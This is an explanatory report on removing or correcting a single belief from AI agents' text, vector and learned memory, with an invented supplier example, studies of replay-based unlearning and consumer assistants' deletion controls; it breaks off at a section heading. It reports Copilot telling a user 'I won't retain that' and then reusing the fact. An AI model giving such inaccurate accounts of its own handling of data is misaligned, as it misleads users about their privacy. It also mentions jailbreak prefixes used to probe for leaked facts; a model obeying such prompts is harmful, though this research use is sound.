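# Deleting or correcting one belief in an AI agent's text, vector and learned memory

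## What it means to remove one belief from an agent's memory

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out a task over many steps, calling tools such as email, web search or a code editor. The model starts each call with only its trained parameters and the text the program gives it, so an agent needs memory outside the call to recall what happened last week. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), uses "agent memory" to mean information or execution state that persists beyond a single model call and that the agent can use later.

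Much of what accumulates in an agent's memory is useful, such as a user's preferences, a project's build commands or the outcome of an earlier order. But some of it is wrong, out of date or private, and someone may want to remove one item and leave everything else unchanged. This report calls that item a belief, meaning a fact or conclusion in an agent's memory that can shape its later answers or actions, without implying that the agent has a mind.

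### How an agent writes, retrieves and rewrites memory

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes the process as two equations. An agent that receives an input $x_t$ at step $t$ chooses its action by

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

and then updates its memory by

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t).$$

Here $M_t$ is the memory, $R$ retrieves the parts of it relevant to the input, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, usually an LLM with parameters $\theta$. The agent's goals are $g_t$, the feedback from its environment is $o_t$, and any reward signal is $r_t$.

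Most of the difficulty with deletion comes from $U$, which does more than append. Du notes that in a well-designed system it also summarises, merges duplicates, settles contradictions and sometimes deletes. Du adds that one bad write can pollute the store for a long time, because the output of $U$ feeds the next step's decisions. Since $U$ makes new items from old ones, a memory soon holds both source records and derived memories. A source record came from outside, such as a user message, a document or a tool result. A derived memory is anything the agent produced from other items, such as an extracted fact, a summary, a profile entry or a reusable skill.

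*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this persistent memory from the working context, which holds the recent turns of the current conversation. A user who deletes a record mid-conversation may see the agent repeat it a minute later because the text is still in the working context.

### Text, vector and learned memory

The simplest format is text that a person can open and read. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, its coding agent, Claude Code, keeps such notes in a folder for each project. It writes them by default and without asking, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes at the start of every session. The system in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) also groups and revises its notes, which are Markdown documents (text files with light formatting), while the surrounding software preserves the source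 evidence. That software checks that each reference to the evidence is valid, but it cannot guarantee that the agent understood the evidence correctly.

A vector memory finds items by meaning. It turns each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. It answers a query by returning the items whose embeddings are nearest to the query's. It usually stores the text with the embedding, since the LLM needs the text. The same belief can easily end up in several near-duplicate entries with different wording.

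Learned memory stores experience in trained parameters or internal states. In the general form for parameters, described in *NextMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent's history produces a change $\Delta\theta^t$ to the base parameters $\theta^0$, and the agent answers using a model with parameters $\theta^0 + \Delta\theta^t$. The change applies to every answer, so no retrieval step is needed. NextMem's own method instead encodes each passage as a short sequence of vectors that the model reads directly in place of words, whereas the embeddings in a vector memory are used only to find a text.

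Deployed agents mostly store memories as text, often with an embedding index over it. Du calls such hybrid stores the norm in production. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) compares six common memory systems. Two search by embedding similarity, one combines that with keyword search, and three are cloud services that do not expose their retrieval method. The controls offered to users also suggest that memories are mostly stored as text. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the documentation of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude Code, and found saved memories or files that users can view, edit and delete.

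People can read and version text files and carry them from one model provider to another, as AAIF points out. Text takes up room in the model's input, but writing a line takes far less computation than a training run. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, rates external stores strongest on provenance, permissions and deletion logs, and parametric memory, which is stored in the model's weights, weakest on auditability and deletion. It also notes that a standard adapter, a small set of added weights, normally stays fixed after training, so it does not by itself give an agent a memory that grows.

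### An invented example: the Norvik audit

In this invented example, an office agent orders supplies for a small company. In March it read an inspector's email about two suppliers, Norvik and Halvorsen. Halvorsen had failed its safety audit, but the agent recorded the failure under Norvik and drew a conclusion from it.

In text notes, the error takes up two lines:

- Norvik failed its safety audit.
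- Do not order from Norvik.

A vector memory might hold the same error in four entries, each with its own embedding: the extracted fact, a near-duplicate from a later chat ("Norvik's audit came back as a fail"), the order ban, and a monthly summary that briefly mentions the trouble with Norvik alongside late deliveries and a price rise. A search for "failed safety audit" would probably return the fact and its near-duplicate. It could easily miss the ban, which doesn't mention an audit, and the summary, which is mostly about other things.

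Suppose instead that the company trains an adapter on the agent's logs for the month, and the model now passes over Norvik when it picks a supplier. No line of text in the adapter states the claim. The weights that encode it may also encode the agent's ordering habits and its tone in emails, so removing one fact from weights is much harder than erasing a sentence.

### Deletion, correction and suppression

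Deletion removes the belief from memory. Correction replaces it with the right value. Suppression stops the agent from retrieving or stating the belief but leaves it stored.

Logicians worked out the relation between deletion and correction long before LLMs. In the AGM theory of belief change, which dates from the mid-1980s, contraction removes a belief from a set and revision adds a new belief while keeping the set consistent. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) describes the link between them, the Levi identity. In symbols,

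$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p.$$

To revise a belief set $K$ by $p$, an agent first contracts $K$ so that nothing in it implies the opposite of $p$, then adds $p$. If $p$ is "Norvik did not fail its audit", the agent must give up "Norvik failed its safety audit" before adding $p$. But the revised set only has to be consistent, and "do not order from Norvik" does not contradict $p$, so a formally correct revision can leave the order ban in place.

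Real agents often skip the contraction and append the new statement without removing the old one, so the model has to work out which one to use. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions, and that Claude treats memory files as context, not enforced settings.

Some systems suppress old memories by lowering their retrieval weight so that they fade, but Ding and colleagues object that the right query can still bring such a record back. Kumiho, described in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), keeps every past version for auditing and leaves outdated ones out of normal retrieval unless someone asks for them. Soft deletion similarly marks an item as deleted so that searches skip it. For learned memory, Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, list training a model to refuse, lowering the probability of certain outputs, and filtering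 what it produces as forms of suppression. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of specified training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) had already distinguished removal from output suppression.

Papers use different terms for these operations. The graph-memory survey uses "forgetting" for what this report calls suppression, while Xie and colleagues use "memory unlearning" for deletion from an external store without changing the model's weights.

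### Tracing what came from what

A deletion also has to cover memories derived from the deleted record, since these can remain after the record is gone. A provenance graph records which items were used to produce which others, so it can be used to find those memories. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) defines one for conversations. Let context($m'$) be the set of messages in the LLM's context when it generated $m'$. If context($m'$) contains $m$, then $m'$ may carry information from $m$. The dependence set Dep($m$) consists of $m$, every message generated with $m$ in context, every message generated with one of those in context, and so on. Deleting $m$ means removing all of Dep($m$) and nothing else.

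In the Norvik case, the graph runs from the inspector's email to the mistaken fact, and from there to the order ban and the summary. The email is accurate, so the deletion should start at the mistaken fact and keep the email. However, an agent that rereads the email could make the same mistake again, and a correction guards against this better than deletion alone.

The definition tends to remove too much. If the agent wrote an order for printer paper while the Norvik note was in context, the order counts as dependent on the note, even though the note made no difference to it. Ohrimenko accepts that strictness but allows an application or a user to decide otherwise. The graph can also be incomplete, because it contains only the links that someone recorded. Ding and colleagues model a memory item as a value plus seven other fields, including provenance, and observe that most systems represent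 only the value explicitly. They also note that auditing can conflict with erasure, because a provenance log that nobody can alter may preserve content that a user wants deleted.

### Three aims, and how one operation can split them

Ohrimenko lists four reasons people ask for a belief to be removed: the user shared something confidential, the information has changed, the user does not want it to influence future answers, or the agent might leak it through a tool. These requests involve three separate aims: the agent should stop acting on the belief, it should use the right value, and nobody should be able to recover the old one. In the Norvik case, the company mostly cares about the first two. A patient who has told an assistant about a diagnosis may care only about the last.

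The table applies five operations to the two-line notes and assumes that the agent follows what it reads.

| Operation | Agent stops acting on it | Agent uses the right value | Nobody can recover the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete only the audit line | No, the order ban remains | No | No, the ban still points to a problem and copies may exist |
| Delete both lines | Yes, unless it derives the claim again | No, the notes do not mention Halvorsen | Only if no summary, backup or file history has a copy |
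| Hide both lines from retrieval | Yes, while the filter works | No | No, both lines remain stored |
| Add "Halvorsen failed, not Norvik" and remove the ban | Probably, though the old audit line is still there | Probably | No, and the correction itself repeats the old claim |
| Overwrite both lines with "Halvorsen failed its safety audit" | Yes | Yes | Only if no summary, backup or file history has a copy |

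The fourth operation would be a sensible way to repair a purchasing error but a bad response to a privacy request. An explicit "not Norvik" helps the agent avoid repeating the old mistake, but it also lets any later reader see what the mistake was.

### Ways to check a removal

Residue is anything that still lets someone recover the belief, or lets the agent act on it, after deletion. Seven checks test for residue in different places.

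- Inspecting the store means opening the notes or listing the records and searching for "Norvik". A hit proves that something survived, but an empty result covers only the wording and the places searched, and a learned module has no lines to read.
- Asking the agent tests its behaviour directly, preferably in a fresh session so that the current conversation cannot supply the answer. Silence is weak evidence, because the retriever may have missed a surviving record or the model may have declined to answer.
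- Adversarial probing tries harder: Xie and colleagues use indirect questions, role play, jailbreak prefixes (text meant to override a model's refusals), true-or-false guesses and multi-step reasoning. A specific leak shows that the belief survives, whereas a clean result covers only the attacks that the tester tried.
- Handing a reader all surviving records bypasses the retriever. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, give a model every remaining item that traces back to the original disclosure or to supporting evidence, which shows what the memory still supports but depends on a complete list of those items and on the reader's skill.
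- Reading the raw storage means examining database files, logs and backups below the level of the memory software. It can expose soft-deleted text, but it cannot rule out copies on machines that nobody examined or information in a form that a text search does not match.
- The never-learned comparison sets the agent after deletion against one that never received the belief. It can reveal side effects that no direct question would uncover, but it needs a second agent or model, and matching behaviour does not show that the old data has left the disk.
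- Proving erasure replaces sampling with an argument about the procedure, for example that the operator retrained a module without the record or destroyed the only key to an encrypted copy. Such a proof holds only under its assumptions, and a provider that secretly kept another copy falls outside them.

The never-learned comparison has an exact form for trained models. Yoon and colleagues take a training set $D$ and a forget set $F$ within it, and compare the model after unlearning, $\Theta'$, with a model $\Theta_R$ retrained from scratch on $D$ without $F$. Training involves chance, so the comparison is between distributions of models, written $\mathcal{L}$. Unlearning is exact if the two distributions are identical, and approximate if

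$$\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \le \tau$$

for a chosen measure of distance and a tolerance $\tau$. For notes or a vector memory, the equivalent is to run the agent again on the same history with the belief left out.

An agent that refuses to discuss Norvik at all fails this standard, even though it would pass a question-and-answer test because it never repeats the false claim. An agent that had never stored the claim would discuss Norvik freely and order from it like any other supplier, so the refusal is a trace of the belief.

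Xie and colleagues use a different control, a conversation that contains the belief but replaces the request to forget it with small talk. This shows whether the agent stored the belief in the first place. Without that check, an agent that never stored anything would get a perfect score for forgetting.

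## Deleting a line from a text note

Text notes are the easiest format to correct, because a person can open the file, read the claim and change it. But the old text can remain in the service's version history, in other notes that repeat or depend on it, and in any session that has already loaded it.

### What the delete call removes

Each session in Claude Managed Agents, a service hosted by Anthropic, starts with no record of the last one. To carry information between sessions, a developer attaches a memory store, a collection of text documents that Anthropic calls memories. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the store appears as a folder in the agent's sandbox (the isolated computer it works on), and the agent reads and writes the documents with its ordinary file tools. A memory can hold up to 100 kilobytes, or about 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), and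 a store can hold up to 2,000 memories.

The delete call takes the identifiers of a store and a memory, removes that memory's whole file, and returns a confirmation. If the Norvik line shares a file with thirty other notes about suppliers, the call deletes those too. To remove only that line, the developer has to use the update call to rewrite the file without it, or let the agent edit the file. Anthropic recommends many small files over a few large ones, and small files also make deletion more precise.

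Both calls can check that the stored text hasn't changed since a person read it. Without this check, if an agent adds a line to a file after the person reads it but before they save an edited copy, the save wipes out the new line. The caller can send a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text the person read, and the service makes the change only if the stored text still matches. Anthropic's *Delete a Memory* specifies that a delete request with the wrong hash fails and removes nothing.

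Neither call erases the old text. Every change to a memory produces a version, which is a copy of the text at that moment. Versions belong to the store, not the memory. According to the reference for the delete call, "Deleting a memory doesn't delete its versions." Anyone with API access to the store can list the old versions, read them, and write one back as a live memory.

The service keeps each version for at least 30 days. It keeps the most recent versions regardless of age, so the history of a file that rarely changes can last longer. A user who wants a diagnosis removed therefore can't count on it being gone after 30 days.

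Redaction removes the text sooner. According to Anthropic's *Versions de mémoire*, it is the only way to alter an existing version. Redaction erases the content but keeps the record of who made the change and when. A developer cannot redact the current version of a live memory, so they have to edit or delete the memory before redacting that version.

Each version of the file that contains the line needs its own redaction call. If the agent writes the Norvik line on 3 March and changes other parts of the file twelve times before someone removes the line in April, thirteen versions need redacting.

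Deleting the whole store is simpler, but it also removes every other memory in it. Anthropic's *Memory Stores* specifies that none of the store's memories or versions can be retrieved afterwards. Archiving a store only makes it read-only and keeps it out of new sessions, so the text remains.

### Correcting the Norvik notes

Suppose the company from the earlier example keeps its agent's notes in such a store. The file `suppliers.md` contains the audit line and the order ban. A second file, `gloves.md`, contains a line the agent wrote later: "Use Halvorsen for gloves, the other firm has safety problems."

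A search for "Norvik" finds the first two lines but misses the one about gloves, which doesn't name Norvik. That line is now the most harmful of the three because it recommends the supplier that actually failed the audit. To find it, someone has to search for related words such as "audit", "safety" and "supplier", then read the purchasing files in full. That takes a few minutes for a dozen files, but a full store could hold about 50 million tokens, which is too much for a person to read.

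A leftover rule is easy to miss because it may never cause a visible error. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. The field then moved towards preprints and white papers, and for months one line near the top of the memory file filtered out useful material. The only sign was that colleagues kept emailing papers the tool should have found first. Illingworth found the line by reading the file, and says that asking the tool to describe its own rules would not have revealed it.

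Once the lines are found, the company has to decide which of them depend on the mistake. AAIF gives the example of a test report, a project note that quotes it, and a piece of guidance based on both. Both of the guidance's sources rely on the same test, so correcting the report means reviewing the note and the guidance as well. A line can also have support other than the mistake. If Norvik is on the banned list partly because it delivers late, the ban may still be justified without the audit claim.

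Assuming that the audit was the only reason, the edits are:

- "Norvik failed its safety audit" becomes "Halvorsen failed its safety audit".
- "Do not order from Norvik" goes. The company may want the same ban on Halvorsen, but that is a new decision.
- The line about gloves goes too, or changes to recommend Norvik.

A model could make these edits, but someone should check what else it changed. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method called ERASE, which looks up the five stored facts closest to each new statement and asks a model whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one. A model answering from the edited store gave an outdated answer only 1.3% of the time. But the editing model deleted facts about other entities that the new statement didn't affect. For 13.3% of the facts, no version remained in the search results.

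Rewriting an entry can leave the old value in a past-tense clause, for example "Norvik, which was thought to have failed its audit, ...". In another test in *StaleBench*, a larger model turned the notes of one memory library into a chronology that included information that wasn't in the statements it had received. Answers based on those notes were right 61% of the time, compared with 83% for a smaller model's notes. Few of the wrong answers gave the old value, and most gave something else.

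The final check is to read the edited files in full, then open a fresh session and ask the agent to choose a glove supplier. In that session, the agent should look up its notes the way it normally does. AAIF describes how OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps its notes in files and searches them through a separate index. After someone edits a file, a search can still return the old wording until the software rebuilds the index, even though the file itself shows the new wording.

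### Stale notes in Anthropic's Pokémon experiments

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory*, published on 6 November 2026, contains concrete evidence of how bad notes affect an agent. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the report, describes the experiments. Anthropic had several Claude models play the video game *Pokémon Red*, each with a folder for notes that it could read and change.

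After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. It had made a file for every battle, item and character it encountered. As the game changed, the notes went out of date, and the model spent more and more of its time on them. At one point it began a fourth "master" folder and spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine, without making a move in the game. Claude Fable 5 had nine files and four badges after about as many steps.

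Fable 5 is a far stronger model, so the difference in badges can't be attributed to the notes alone. But its approach would make deletion easier, because it didn't record anything the game already displayed, such as its money or its position on the map. An office agent could likewise look up a supplier's audit status in the official register each time instead of saving it, so only the register would need correcting.

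In a second experiment, one of Claude's notes was wrong. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system, from west to east. Claude used the Pokémon Center, a building on the west side, as its landmark but recorded it as being on the east. On leaving the building, Claude concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and marked that part of the route as done. It then fell down a one-way slope that led back the way it had come. It did this three times, attributing the failure to its navigation rather than the note, and never reached the next city.

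Anthropic then ran a process called dreaming on the same folder. Between sessions, Claude compares its notes with the session transcripts and rewrites them. Claude caught the error, corrected the note, and on the next attempt walked through Mt. Moon to the city. The example shows how a single false line can lead an agent to misread evidence that contradicts it, but it is only one example, chosen by Anthropic, and doesn't show how often dreaming catches or introduces mistakes.

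The correction was possible only because the transcripts still existed, but keeping them is a drawback when the request is about privacy. AAIF notes that dreaming in Managed Agents reads a memory store and past transcripts, then writes its results to a new store, leaving the original unchanged. If a user deletes a diagnosis from the notes but the transcripts remain, a later dreaming run could add it back. If dreaming runs before the deletion, both stores may contain the diagnosis.

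According to a Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박정환, 2026), Anthropic's report separates memory into four layers: transcripts, notes, linked wiki pages, and short text that the software loads at the start of each session. A complete search for a belief has to cover all four. A later section covers the larger job of repairing the wiki pages and other summaries.

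The report also suggests how to write notes that are easier to correct. 机器之心 describes a series of database questions in which Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses, while most of Opus 5's entries gave a rule and how the model knew it was right. A note reading "Do not order from Norvik (failed audit, inspector's email, March)" would turn up in a search for "audit", and whoever found it would know which email to check.

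### Erasing the old line or adding a correction

The company could instead leave the old line and add the correction below it. The agent would then have to choose between the two.

When a memory holds both the old and new versions of a fact, small models often answer with the old one. *TASK Memory* (2026) stored 100 facts, revised 50, and kept both the old and new entries. With ordinary keyword search over the entries, Qwen3-8B gave the old value in 53% of its answers about revised facts, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 14%. Both models are small by late 2026 standards, and the gap between them suggests that the risk depends heavily on the model.

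The same study then added links recording which entry had replaced which. With perfect links and a text-only memory, Qwen3-8B's share of correct answers rose from 33% to 86%. For Llama-3.1-8B, answers with the old value fell from 13% to zero, but correct answers also fell, from 70% to 59%, so removing the old value doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the new one.

Keeping contradictory entries can be worse than having no memory. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports a study in which an agent that only appended to its memory scored 0.21 once the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

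A correction also has to be where the agent will see it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tests an agent that inherits a one-line memory based on a record from day 31. On day 68 a newer record replaces that one, but nobody updates the memory, and on day 79 the agent has to make a decision. The memory looks the same as it would if no newer record existed. If the agent looks up the original record, the archive also shows the newer one, but the agent has a limited number of lookups and may use them on other things. A correction to the Norvik notes could therefore easily go unread if it were filed in a separate "errata" document.

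If the old value has to stay on record, it seems best to mention it in a sentence inside the new entry. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared this method with keeping old and new values as separate dated links in a graph. The model correctly answered 79 of 81 questions about earlier values with the sentence but 72 with the graph, because displaying the replaced links showed it outdated values again.

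Overwriting can also remove something that is still true. In the same study, the system had wrongly filed a permanent allergy under the patient's current state of health, so when the patient caught a cold, the update worked as designed and replaced the allergy with the cold.

For an ordinary mistake like the one about Norvik, overwriting the line is usually the best choice. Anthropic's example of an update does this, replacing "Always use tabs, not spaces." with "CORRECTED: Always use 2-space indentation." The new text shows that the rule changed without repeating the old one. A privacy request also requires redacting the earlier versions.

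### When a session has already read the note

All of this fixes the notes for future sessions. A session that has already read the Norvik line still has a copy in its conversation. If it is long-running, it may also have used the line in summaries of earlier turns, written to save space, or in plans for later steps. The model also keeps a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for each token it has read, including those in the Norvik line, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token.

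Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, tested what happens when someone asks the agent in such a session to forget information. The goal, which they call execution-state unlearning, is for the agent to behave after the request as if it had never seen the information. This matters for security as well as privacy, because a detector may flag a malicious instruction on a web page only after the agent has read the page and made plans based on it.

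The researchers built 280 test sessions from three existing benchmarks. In LongMemEval (100 sessions), the target was a fact loaded from the agent's memory, such as a home address. In ToolSandbox (100), it was an identifier returned by a tool, and in AgentDojo (80), it was part of a tool result in a workplace, banking or travel task. In each session the agent did some unrelated work, read the target, and then used it in an answer and, depending on the benchmark, in a summary or a plan. The researchers then applied each method of forgetting to an identical copy of the resulting state. They counted a leak if the target appeared in the agent's final answer, in what it sent to a tool, or in what it wrote back to memory. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B.

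All the figures in the table are from Yao and colleagues. The first two columns of figures show the share of sessions that leaked, for LongMemEval, ToolSandbox and AgentDojo in that order. The last column comes from a separate test of behaviour.

| Method | Leaks on an ordinary task | Leaks on at least one of six probes | Avoids the provider that the user had ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.86 / 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 |
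| Delete the memory record | 0.86 / 1.00 / 0.97 | not reported | 1.00 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0.38 / 0.72 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Remove the source text, keep what the agent derived from it | 0.84 / 0.94 / 0.39 | 0.80 / 0.97 / 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Rerun the whole session without the target | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Restore an earlier state and replay | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.32 |

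Deleting the record left leakage at 0.86 to 1.00, the same as doing nothing. The deletion changed the stored file, but the session kept working from its own copy.

Telling the agent to forget appeared to work much better, with no leaks on AgentDojo, but the AgentDojo task never gave the agent a reason to reveal the target. The researchers then probed the same state in six ways: the ordinary task, a direct question, a request to think step by step, a request to list what the agent knew, a half-finished sentence to complete, and a question about what it had been told to forget. At least one of these probes recovered the target in every session. The last one alone recovered it in 87% to 100% of cases, as might be expected, since the instruction to forget names the target.

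Removing the source text did not remove the information, because the agent had already copied it into its summaries and plans, often in a paraphrase that a search for the exact words would miss.

The behavioural test looked for influence that doesn't appear in what the agent writes. A user ruled out one of two nearly identical providers and later withdrew that preference, and the agent then had to choose between the two. After source redaction, the agent still avoided the rejected provider in 80% of episodes and never mentioned the reason. An agent that had never seen the preference avoided the same provider in 32% of episodes, so the remaining influence amounts to 48 percentage points. The test was small, with 30 preferences, each run with the providers in both orders.

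The researchers also tried a more thorough search and replace. They redacted forbidden words from the entire transcript and rebuilt the session from what was left, but the agent still avoided the provider every time. When they added the provider's name to the list and redacted the agent's own summary as well, the avoidance rate fell to 35%, close to the baseline. Redaction can work, but only if someone knows the exact words in advance and removes them from everything the agent has written.

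Cutting the target out of the KV cache did worse. The target still leaked in up to 93% of sessions, because the model had computed the neighbouring entries while reading it. Cutting it out also disrupted the agent's later actions more than leaving it in place did.

### Restoring the session and replaying the rest

The remedy that Yao and colleagues propose is to go back to the moment before the agent read the target and run the session forward again without it. They describe the session as a series of states. At step $k$ the agent receives an observation $o_k$, such as a user message or a tool result, and moves from one state to the next:

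$$R_k = F(R_{k-1},\ o_k).$$

The state $R_k$ includes the KV cache, the working memory and any pending plans. Suppose the session has run for $T$ steps and the belief entered at step $t$. Imagine a twin agent that received the same observations, except that the belief was missing from $o_t$. The two agents' states are identical up to step $t-1$ because their observations were the same. From step $t$ onwards, the belief may influence any state, since the agent computed each one from the state before it.

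The method, called Provenance-Guided Selective Replay, uses this in four stages:

1. While the session runs, the software keeps a provenance graph and a log of observations. When a request to forget arrives, it uses the graph to find the step $t$ at which the belief first entered.
2. It restores the last saved state before $t$. For the KV cache this only means cutting off everything after that point.
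3. It removes the belief from the logged observations and feeds them to the agent again in order.
4. The agent produces new summaries and plans as it goes. Tools that could affect the outside world run only in simulation, so the agent doesn't send the same email twice.

If the software saved the state just before $t$, the replay covers steps $t$ to $T$, which is

$$T - t + 1$$

steps. For a session of $T = 100$ steps in which the belief entered at $t = 90$, the software restores the state after step 89 and replays steps 90 to 100, which makes 11 steps. Rerunning the whole session would take 100. If the belief had entered at step 5, the replay would take 96 steps and save almost nothing.

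Yao and colleagues also prove that no exact method limited to reading stored data and running the agent forward can do better in the worst case. Every state saved from step $t$ onwards comes from the agent that saw the belief, so the latest saved state that the twin shares is $R_{t-1}$. Each run of $F$ moves the twin forward one step, so reaching step $T$ takes $T - t + 1$ runs.

The proof that the replayed agent ends up in exactly the twin's state rests on three assumptions.

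**Fixed randomness.** Language models usually pick words partly at random, so two runs with the same input can differ. The replay has to use the same random choices or none. With matched random seeds, the replayed agent's text matched the fully rerun agent's token for token in all 450 comparisons. With independent seeds, the researchers found no detectable difference in behaviour, though they note that this doesn't prove there is none.

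**Reproducible observations.** Apart from the missing belief, everything the agent sees after step $t$ has to match what the twin would have seen. That is plausible for a file or a saved tool result, but often false for people's replies. If the agent told the purchasing manager that Norvik had failed its audit and the manager replied "Then order from Halvorsen", the twin would never have received that reply. Removing the word "Norvik" from the log would leave the reply in place, because the reply doesn't contain it.

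**No irreversible outside effects.** A replay can discard a draft order, but it can't take back an order that Halvorsen has already shipped.

How much computation selective replay saves also depends on the comparison. In the main experiment, it recomputed an average of 133 tokens per session, against 1,235 for a full rerun. But serving software commonly caches the unchanged beginning of a conversation, and a full rerun with this caching recomputed only 202. The remaining saving came from recognising later turns that were unrelated to the target, which made up half of the turns in these sessions. The software could feed in the existing text of those turns instead of generating it again word by word. The experiment identified these turns for the software, but a real system would have to identify them itself. When every later turn depended on the target, the cached rerun recomputed as many tokens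 as selective replay.

The replay needs a log of the original observations. For a privacy request, the operator also has to scrub that log afterwards, because it contains the text the user wants deleted.

If an agent lacks this machinery, a cruder option is to end the session and start a new one from the corrected notes. This loses any unfinished work that exists only in the session. The old session may write the belief back into the notes for as long as it runs, so the company should close it and then reread the files.

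## Asking a chat assistant to forget a fact

The companies behind ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude keep the assistants' memory on their own servers, and users can reach only what the settings pages display. A single fact can also be stored in several places. If a user mentions a diagnosis, it stays in the chat where they typed it. The assistant may also have created a saved memory, a short separate entry such as "Has type 2 diabetes", and may have included the diagnosis in a summary of the user that the software rewrites as new chats come in. Uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail can hold further copies.

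### What the user can see and delete

ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting one can leave the other in place. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user who wants a fact gone has to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then remove the fact from the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), stored files and connected apps.

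The user can read the summary and type corrections into it, but it leaves out some of what ChatGPT can draw on. The summary's "Don't mention this again" option suppresses a fact by making ChatGPT refer to it less often, but doesn't delete its source. Switching Memory off doesn't delete chats either, and ChatGPT may form new memories from the remaining chats if the user switches Memory back on.

Copilot keeps a list of saved memories, which users can delete one at a time or all at once. Microsoft says Copilot also merges related memories and updates old ones, so an entry may not be worded the way the user remembers. Separately, Copilot draws inferences from past chats. If the user turns that feature off, Copilot deletes the inferences after 30 days, but Microsoft warns that turning it back on within 30 days of the deletion restores them. On work accounts, details inferred from chats disappear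 within seven days if the user has deleted every chat that mentioned them.

Gemini allows finer deletion of the chat itself, since users can remove a single item, a day or their whole history from their activity page. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* also describes a memory summary that eligible users can view, edit and delete from. If the fact came from a connected app, deleting the original email or photo may take days to affect Gemini's answers.

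In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) describes asking Gemini to forget a harmless fact it had stored, that Ellis owned two cats. After Ellis typed "Remove the fact that I have two cats", Gemini could no longer give the number, but it still had a record that Ellis had changed something about cats. If the deleted fact were a diabetes diagnosis, a record that the user had removed something about diabetes would reveal most of the secret.

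Claude sorts its memory into topics, and users can edit or delete each one, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. Users can also reset memory, which permanently deletes all of it, or pause it, in which case Claude doesn't add new conversations to memory then or later. Paid users can ask Claude to search their old chats, so a fact deleted from the topics could still turn up in a search.

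The table lists how long copies remain after the user deletes something. The chat retention periods come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and the other two companies' help pages.

| Assistant | After the user deletes a chat | Copies that can last longer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Leaves the account view at once and OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Separately saved files and memories; chats already stripped of identity; anything needed for security or legal reasons |
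| Copilot, work account | Inferred details go within 7 days if no other chat mentions them | Saved memories, until the user deletes them |
| Gemini | Leaves view at once and Google's storage in about two months | Encrypted backups, up to six months; chats that human reviewers read, up to three years |
| Claude | Leaves the history at once and back-end storage within 30 days | Anything needed to enforce Anthropic's policies or comply with the law |

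OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Google's three-year exception exists because the company disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to outside reviewers, so deleting the chat from the account later doesn't delete the reviewers' copy. The text of the chat may still identify the user, and Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

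If nobody deletes a chat, ChatGPT keeps it indefinitely unless an employer's policy removes it, while Gemini deletes it after 18 months by default.

### Facts that came back

In August 2026 Ohrimenko tried deleting facts from three of these products. In ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, the user shared a fact and asked the assistant to forget it, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the user removed the fact from the saved memories and also asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot replied that it wouldn't retain the information, but referred to it later in the same chat.

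Both results are consistent with the help pages, which tell users to delete the chat too. But a user who reads the assistant's reply, "I won't retain that," has little reason to look for a second copy.

In the Gemini test, the user did delete messages. The user first asked Gemini 3.6 Flash to keep its answers short and use only information from the chat, then wrote "I live in Paris" and asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums. Next, the user deleted messages 3 to 6, which removed every message containing the word "Paris". The answers about swimming in the Seine and visiting the Louvre remained.

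The user then asked for a paragraph for a job application, giving thirty years' experience as an accountant and leaving the preferred city for Gemini to fill in. Gemini filled in Paris. Ohrimenko was not in France at the time, so the device's location is an unlikely explanation. These are single demonstrations and don't show how often a deleted fact comes back, but the mechanism is fairly clear. Gemini had reworded the fact in its own answers, and the user's deletion didn't remove those.

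### How DeLLM finds the dependent messages

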